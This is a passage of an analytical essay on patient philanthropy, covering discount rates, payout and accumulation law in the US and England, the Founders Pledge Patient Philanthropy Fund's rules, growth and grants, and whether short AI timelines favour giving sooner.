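| 0.5% (Trammell; Dickens's low total) | +2.0% | +0.5% | −0.6% |
| 2.3% (Dickens's high total) | +0.2% | −1.4% | −2.4% |
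| 4.5% (the critic's estimate) | −2.1% | −3.6% | −4.6% |

Waiting is better than giving now by a wide margin only if η and the risk are both low. Trammell accepted that his argument about investing for rich people centuries from now fails if value drift and expropriation together exceed the impatience built into interest rates.

He also thought that uncertainty about the risk favours waiting, because the risk might be very low. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4.5% a year. At the average rate of 2.5%, the fund would have an 8% chance of surviving a century. But its chance is 61% at the lower rate and 1% at the higher one, which averages 31%, the same as with a constant risk of about 1.2% a year. The longer the wait, the more the chance of survival depends on the lower rate, though over a century the fund would still probably fail.

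Dickens's widest range was for changes in giving opportunities, which he thought could be worth anything from 10% a year in favour of waiting to 10% a year against it, depending on the cause. For global poverty he guessed a total discount rate of 0.5% to 1%. For more neglected causes he thought learning might make the rate negative, in which case a donor should wait until the learning slows down. So a donor who cares about the long-term future can't simply apply the figures in the table.

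### Is it legal to wait?

The law in the United States and in England and Wales makes waiting much less rewarding for some kinds of institution but doesn't ban it. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the stronger claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies.

American private foundations, usually funded by a few people, have faced a payout rule since the Tax Reform Act of 1969. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations*, a foundation must generally spend 5% of its assets each year, not counting those it uses directly in its charitable work. Section 4942 of the U.S. Code, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, imposes a 30% tax on money that a foundation fails to pay out on time. According to the IRS's guidance, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation can set money aside for certain major projects for up to 60 months.

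A foundation can follow this 5% payout rule and still last forever, but it can't grow much. With a 5.2% return, the payout stops it from growing at all after inflation. With a 7% return, it grows about fivefold in a century, compared with 868-fold if it paid nothing out.

Donor-advised funds are accounts at public charities from which donors recommend grants. The 5% rule covers private foundations, so it doesn't force these donors to recommend anything in a given year. In June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have imposed payout requirements on donor-advised funds, which then held almost $150 billion. Trammell suggested in the interview that charitable trusts avoid the 5% rule as well. That is doubtful for American trusts, since Civic Source's *Title 26, Chapter 42* lists a separate section applying these taxes to certain trusts without a tax exemption.

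In England and Wales, a charitable trust's power to keep adding income to its capital normally ends after 21 years under *Restriction on accumulation for charitable trusts*. The official commentary on the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* explains that a founder can instead choose to make the power last for the rest of their life. The limit doesn't apply to arrangements made by a court or the Charity Commission. By contrast, private trusts created since April 2010 can accumulate income for as long as they exist.

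The English limit applies only to income, which normally includes dividends but not rises in share prices. If dividends make up 3 percentage points of a 5.2% annual return, a trust that reinvests them for 21 years and then spends them as they arrive still grows about 16-fold in a century, compared with 159-fold if it could reinvest everything. The limit also covers only property held on trust, so it may not apply to a charity set up as a company.

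So a donor in either country can legally wait if she chooses the right kind of institution, but she may not always be able to. Bouchard guesses that governments would almost certainly outlaw patient foundations if they began to grow as rich as their supporters project. "Almost certainly" seems too confident, but politicians have already tried to tighten the rules for much smaller sums. Trammell himself mentioned a failed British proposal to copy the American 5% rule, and thought such a change would become more likely if the funds grew very large.

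### Should past donors have this power?

There are also reasons of principle for limiting philanthropy that outlasts its donors. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, starts from Thomas Jefferson's view that the dead have no rights over the earth. Lechterman argues that people can tolerate each other's charitable choices partly because everyone alive is free to make their own, but later generations have to live with the choices of earlier ones and can't influence them in return. He calls their interest in running their own affairs "generational sovereignty".

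Lechterman thinks control by the dead is objectionable to the extent that they could not make sound judgments about distant conditions. ScotsCare, which began about four hundred years ago to help poor Scots in London, may now have more money than that purpose needs. He wants the law to stop dead donors' mistakes from binding later generations, but he doesn't conclude that governments should abolish long-term charities. He also discusses a defence of long-term giving by the political theorists Chiara Cordelli and Rob Reich, who argue that charities can prepare for rare disasters and pay for long-term projects that elected governments neglect.

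A patient fund could largely avoid relying on outdated judgments by letting future trustees choose what to support. But this freedom makes value drift easier, and the trustees would still spend the money without answering to voters.

Trammell's objection to forced payouts comes from his model of patient and impatient funders. Critics accuse donors of hoarding money in donor-advised funds, or even of using them to evade tax. Trammell argues that saving can be a rational response to other people spending too fast, and that a payout rule can destroy most of what a patient donor could achieve by her own standards. In an essay on attempts to get major American donors to give faster, Bridgespan (2026) acknowledges that people may disagree about whether philanthropy is slow.

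Trammell's model shows what a payout rule costs a patient donor, but it can't show that other people should let the donor avoid the rule. The strongest reason to allow it is that the people the donor might help in 2126 can't vote now. That is a good reason to tolerate a fund of a few million or even a few billion dollars, but a much weaker reason to let a few trustees control a substantial share of the world's wealth, as happens in Trammell's most extreme scenario.

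## What has the Patient Philanthropy Fund done, and should it spend now?

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is Founders Pledge's attempt to follow its own advice. It pools and invests donations, and its managers plan to make large grants only at exceptional moments, which may be decades or centuries away.

Founders Pledge was considering a long-term investment fund before it published *Investing to give*. On 9 January 2020 it announced the idea, under the working title "Legacy Fund", and asked for criticism. It listed three possible advantages of waiting: other investors' impatience, the extra return that shares pay for risk, and more time to learn. It also listed three dangers. The present might be one of the most influential times in history, the fund might lose its money, and the people running it might come to have worse aims or worse judgement. Founders Pledge was very unsure about all six,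 but thought that such a fund, if legal, was more likely than not to be among the best opportunities it knew of for donors who care about the long-term future.

The report came out that October. *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* explains that Founders Pledge created the Fund because it knew of no existing one to recommend to its members. Founders Pledge launched it on 27 October 2021 with $1 million from founding donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

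### Rules and milestones

The Fund is a special trust inside Founders Pledge's UK charity, so the charity must keep the money for the Fund's purpose. As a trust, it may face English law's 21-year limit on adding income to capital, though Founders Pledge hopes to turn it into a separate charity long before the 21 years are up. A committee of five decides on grants: Trammell, Hoeijmakers, Vivalt, the investor Luke Ding, and Max Daniel, who has worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy.

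According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, the committee gives away less than 1% of the Fund each year until an extraordinary need or opportunity arises. These small grants keep the committee in practice and build a record of its decisions. The rest stays in a low-fee global stock index fund. Founders Pledge pays all the running costs.

A reader of the launch announcement asked how Founders Pledge had chosen the fund's growth targets of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. Hoeijmakers admitted that such targets are always somewhat arbitrary. He thought $1 million was achievable, and enough for members to feel comfortable adding $100,000 or more each. He said that at about $10 million, a fund can start buying stakes in private companies without excessive costs or risks. At $100 million, it can pay for its own staff, and Founders Pledge's board would no longer want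 to be responsible for it.

The Fund is meant to become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. Hoeijmakers added the ten-year rule to make the commitment to independence clear. Founders Pledge's current description of the Fund omits the $10 million minimum, so it is unclear whether the Fund would become independent in October 2031 with less than that.

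### Growth and grants

The Fund made its first investment in February 2022. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge reported that donors had contributed £1.52 million and that the investments were worth £1.99 million, a gain of about 30%. Founders Pledge hoped the Fund would reach $10 million "within the next couple of years".

In November 2026, the Fund's webpage listed a total of $3,249,320 (£2,406,904), with no valuation date. That is 21% more in pounds than in November 2024. Annual returns of 10% would produce the same increase over two years without any new donations, so if the figure is recent, new donations have probably been small.

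The Fund must grow by about 25% a year to reach $10 million by October 2031. At 7% a year and with no new donations, it would get there in 2043. At that rate, donors would have to add about $950,000 a year for five years to reach $10 million by 2031. Donations averaged about $650,000 a year in the Fund's first three years, including the founding $1 million.

The committee has made four grants:

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
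| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | An analysis of nuclear security funding | $2,000 |
| 2023 | Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund | Reducing catastrophic risks | $2,000 |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK policy on risks from AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
| 2025 | METR | Measuring what AI systems can do on their own | $5,393 |

These add up to about $12,000. For comparison, Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* shows that its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which gives money away as it comes in, granted $1.67 million in 2025.

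The 2022 grant is the best guide to how the committee might act in an emergency. The MacArthur Foundation, a major funder of nuclear security work, was leaving the field. In *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, Founders Pledge lists the loss of a major funder among the situations in which the Fund might step in. Its researchers thought that giving $2,000 to an organisation working on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic, so they suggested paying Alexandra Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, to study the funding gap. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated the gap at about $5 million a year. She argued that replacing MacArthur's money would not be enough, because the field had been underfunded for years, but that its departure gave other funders a chance to reshape the field.

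This was useful information for $2,000. The grant was about 0.1% of the Fund, so the Fund had roughly $2 million, enough to fill the gap for about five months. A larger gap opened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ended a charitable fund that had awarded about $150–200 million. The Patient Philanthropy Fund could have replaced about 1% of that. In its 2024 review, Founders Pledge wrote that no need or opportunity had yet called for a large grant. That may be right, but a fund this small could hardly have made one.

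The Fund has shown that some donors will pay into such an institution and that its committee can leave the money alone for five years. The 30% gain is little evidence for or against patient philanthropy, because anyone who bought the same index fund on the same days would have made it too. Five years is also far too short to show whether trustees in 2080 will share the founders' aims, and making grants of a few thousand dollars is little preparation for spending tens of millions. Giving What We Can no longer recommends the Fund, but only because it now limits its list to recommendations from evaluators it has vetted and chosen to rely on.

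### Is this the exceptional moment?

Some researchers think humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but not yet the technology to protect itself. If that danger will soon pass, spending money to reduce it now helps protect everyone who might live afterwards, while money kept in an index fund until the danger is over would come too late to help.

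In *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, Founders Pledge suggested that donors who believe this may prefer the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Those who expect worse dangers later may prefer the patient fund, and those who expect dangers to keep returning may want to split their giving. It illustrated the choice with two imaginary startup founders who both worry about AI:

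- Alex thinks that transformative AI may come soon, that it will use roughly the same methods as current systems, and that current safety work is promising. Alex gives 80% to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and 20% to the patient fund.
- Bo thinks that powerful AI will look fundamentally different, so current safety work may be of little use, and that it may arrive suddenly and require enormous resources at short notice. Bo gives 80% to the patient fund and 20% to the other.

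AI has advanced very quickly since Founders Pledge wrote this, mostly through the machine learning methods that Bo expected to become obsolete. Bo's other reason has held up better, because a sudden emergency could still require more money than anyone has ready.

Founders Pledge acknowledged that splitting donations doesn't maximise expected good. If a donor thinks one fund does even 2% more good per dollar, she should apparently give it everything. Founders Pledge replied that such an estimate is unlikely to be robust. But Mary, the donor in *Investing to give*, wanted the highest expected impact, so uncertainty is no reason for her to split unless she has enough money to use up the better fund's best opportunities.

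The opposing view is that if humanity has thousands of centuries ahead of it, this one is unlikely to be the most important, and a donor can save for the one that is. Nathan Young attributed this argument to Trammell in a discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a December 2025 forum post about what sudden wealth does to the effective altruism movement. Young thought the advice had aged very well, because the movement might otherwise have put aside much of FTX's money. Another reader pointed out that FTX's creditors could reclaim some of FTX's grants, especially if the recipients had not yet spent them. Saving would then have made the losses worse.

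The argument from the length of the future is also weaker than it looks. Very few centuries can include the invention of machines that match human abilities, and this seems likely to be one of them. Such direct evidence can outweigh a low starting probability.

A donor's view of when the crucial period will come doesn't settle when she should spend. Even if she is certain that the 22nd century will matter most, she could spend now on better voting systems, less corrupt government, or education that leaves people better able to handle whatever happens in 2150. If a project attracts ten times its cost in money and work within twenty years, it has grown by about 12% a year, while an index fund growing at 7% a year would not quite quadruple in that time. The people the project attracts must still share her aims, as must the future trustees of a fund. If she expects the crisis in 2030, she may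 have good reasons to hold on to her money until then.

### What changes if powerful AI comes soon?

MacAskill's doubts about whether the present is unusually important helped inspire the 2020 proposal. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his view on AI and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* page now describes advanced AI as "arriving sooner than expected", but still presents the patient fund as a reserve that may wait for decades. In its 2024 review, Founders Pledge advised donors who see AI as more urgent to hedge by supporting both kinds of work.

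Rapid AI progress could leave less time in which money is useful. ScienceMon (2025) reasoned in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that if superintelligent AI comes soon and goes badly, donors won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need their help very much. Both outcomes favour giving now. The political theorist Rob Reich similarly argued in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that if AI brings abundance within ten or twenty years, fewer causes will need philanthropy afterwards.

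In the December 2025 discussion, Trammell gave an example that shows how much depends on the time available. He imagined a poor country that would otherwise stagnate for another 200 years. Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting rapid growth, which would add one unit of welfare a year for the rest of that period. Investing the money for a century before spending it raises the chance to 4%. Spending now therefore produces 2 units on average, and waiting produces 4. Bouchard objected that AI might cause rapid growth everywhere in the meantime. If that happened after 50 years, spending now would produce half a unit on average, and waiting a century would produce nothing.

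But AI could also make waiting more profitable. Caleb Maresca replied to ScienceMon that if AI replaces nearly all human labour, returns to capital may rise just as billions of people lose their incomes. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argued that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of the most patient AI investors gaining the most.

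Suppose the best opportunities will do as much good per dollar in ten years as they do now, but there is a 50% chance that money will be useless by then. A fund would have to double to break even, and at 5% a year it would grow only 1.6-fold. If AI multiplied the fund by ten, it would break even despite a 90% chance that money will be useless. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), MacAskill and Tom Davidson considered returns of 10 to 100 times plausible for donors who take transformative AI seriously.

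The Patient Philanthropy Fund may earn far less than that. It holds a broad index of public companies, and Trammell says in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that private companies are already taking a growing share of the returns. The Fund's managers don't plan to invest beyond the index until the Fund has $10 million.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Davidson made a case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress, rather than before it. Charities struggle to grow today because they can't hire enough good people, but AI workers could remove that limit. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might also find extraordinary bargains for a while. A donor could guard against value drift by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.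 But MacAskill and Davidson thought the case was much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worried that good philanthropy might depend on real-world lessons that AI labour couldn't speed up.

In a draft that Manifund saw before publication, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought the figure should be 30–50%. It imagined a donor whose $1 billion is half of this year's funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI stock will have grown tenfold too, and her $10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the funding, she does 50 times as much good by giving now.

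This reverses the situation in Trammell's theory, in which a small patient funder should wait because other funders are spending too soon. If most of a cause's money will arrive late, a patient donor should spend early, when the cause is short of money. In the Asterisk conversation, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic have perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of it a year, the whole Patient Philanthropy Fund would be less than 0.01% of one year's giving. Reich warned that wealthy people have usually given only 1–1.5% a year, so the money may come slowly. *We need unhobbled donors* also expects this and urges individual donors and small grantmakers to give before the money comes.

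A reader of Manifund's post quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who found MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argued that after an intelligence explosion, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and there will be plenty of funding. Manifund's Carol N traced the disagreement to what each expects if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks the possible futures differ so much in value that steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction, and donors may see how to do that only once the explosion has begun. That argument gives donors who mainly want to prevent extinction no reason to wait. The reader who quoted Mowshowitz also noted that some protections take years of preparation, such as testing which crops would grow in a nuclear winter.

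It is also uncertain how heavily a donor should weigh the possibility that AI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the common assumption that short timelines offer much more influence. It recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much good the donor could do if it turned out to be right. For example, a 20% chance of AI within five years should dominate her decision if her money would do ten times as much good in that case, but not if it would do only twice as much.

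### How much should the Fund spend?

Trammell's spending formula can account for both effects of AI if it is applied to all the money for a cause as a single fund. A 50% chance that money becomes useless within ten years amounts to a discount rate of about 7% a year. If η is 1, donors to the cause should together spend about 7% a year, however much AI raises returns. If η is 0.5, they should spend 9% when the return is 5%, and nothing when the return is above 14%. MacAskill's hope that AI workers will let donors spend vast sums well implies a low η, but his worry about slow real-world lessons is a reason to doubt that η is low.

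The Patient Philanthropy Fund's grant to METR was about 0.17% of its assets. If the fund had given away 7% of its assets, it would have given around $230,000, roughly 40 times as much.

There is still a case for keeping some money in reserve. Cook, who helped build a formal model of when to spend on AI safety, assumed that funders could spend their remaining money after a "fire alarm", and that safety research might then do more good per dollar. But Trammell found a problem with how the model handled this period, and Cook has not recalculated the results. Cook guesses that money most likely won't be useful once AI surpasses humans, and that donors should give more aggressively now.

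In its 2020 proposal, Founders Pledge expected to spend the money, even without an extraordinary opportunity, if its estimate of the risk of losing the money rose greatly. It counted existential catastrophe as part of that risk. If advanced AI is arriving sooner than expected, as Founders Pledge now believes, that estimate should have risen. The committee should probably give away several percent of the Fund each year rather than a fraction of one percent, and plan to spend its reserve within years of an AI emergency rather than save it for another century.
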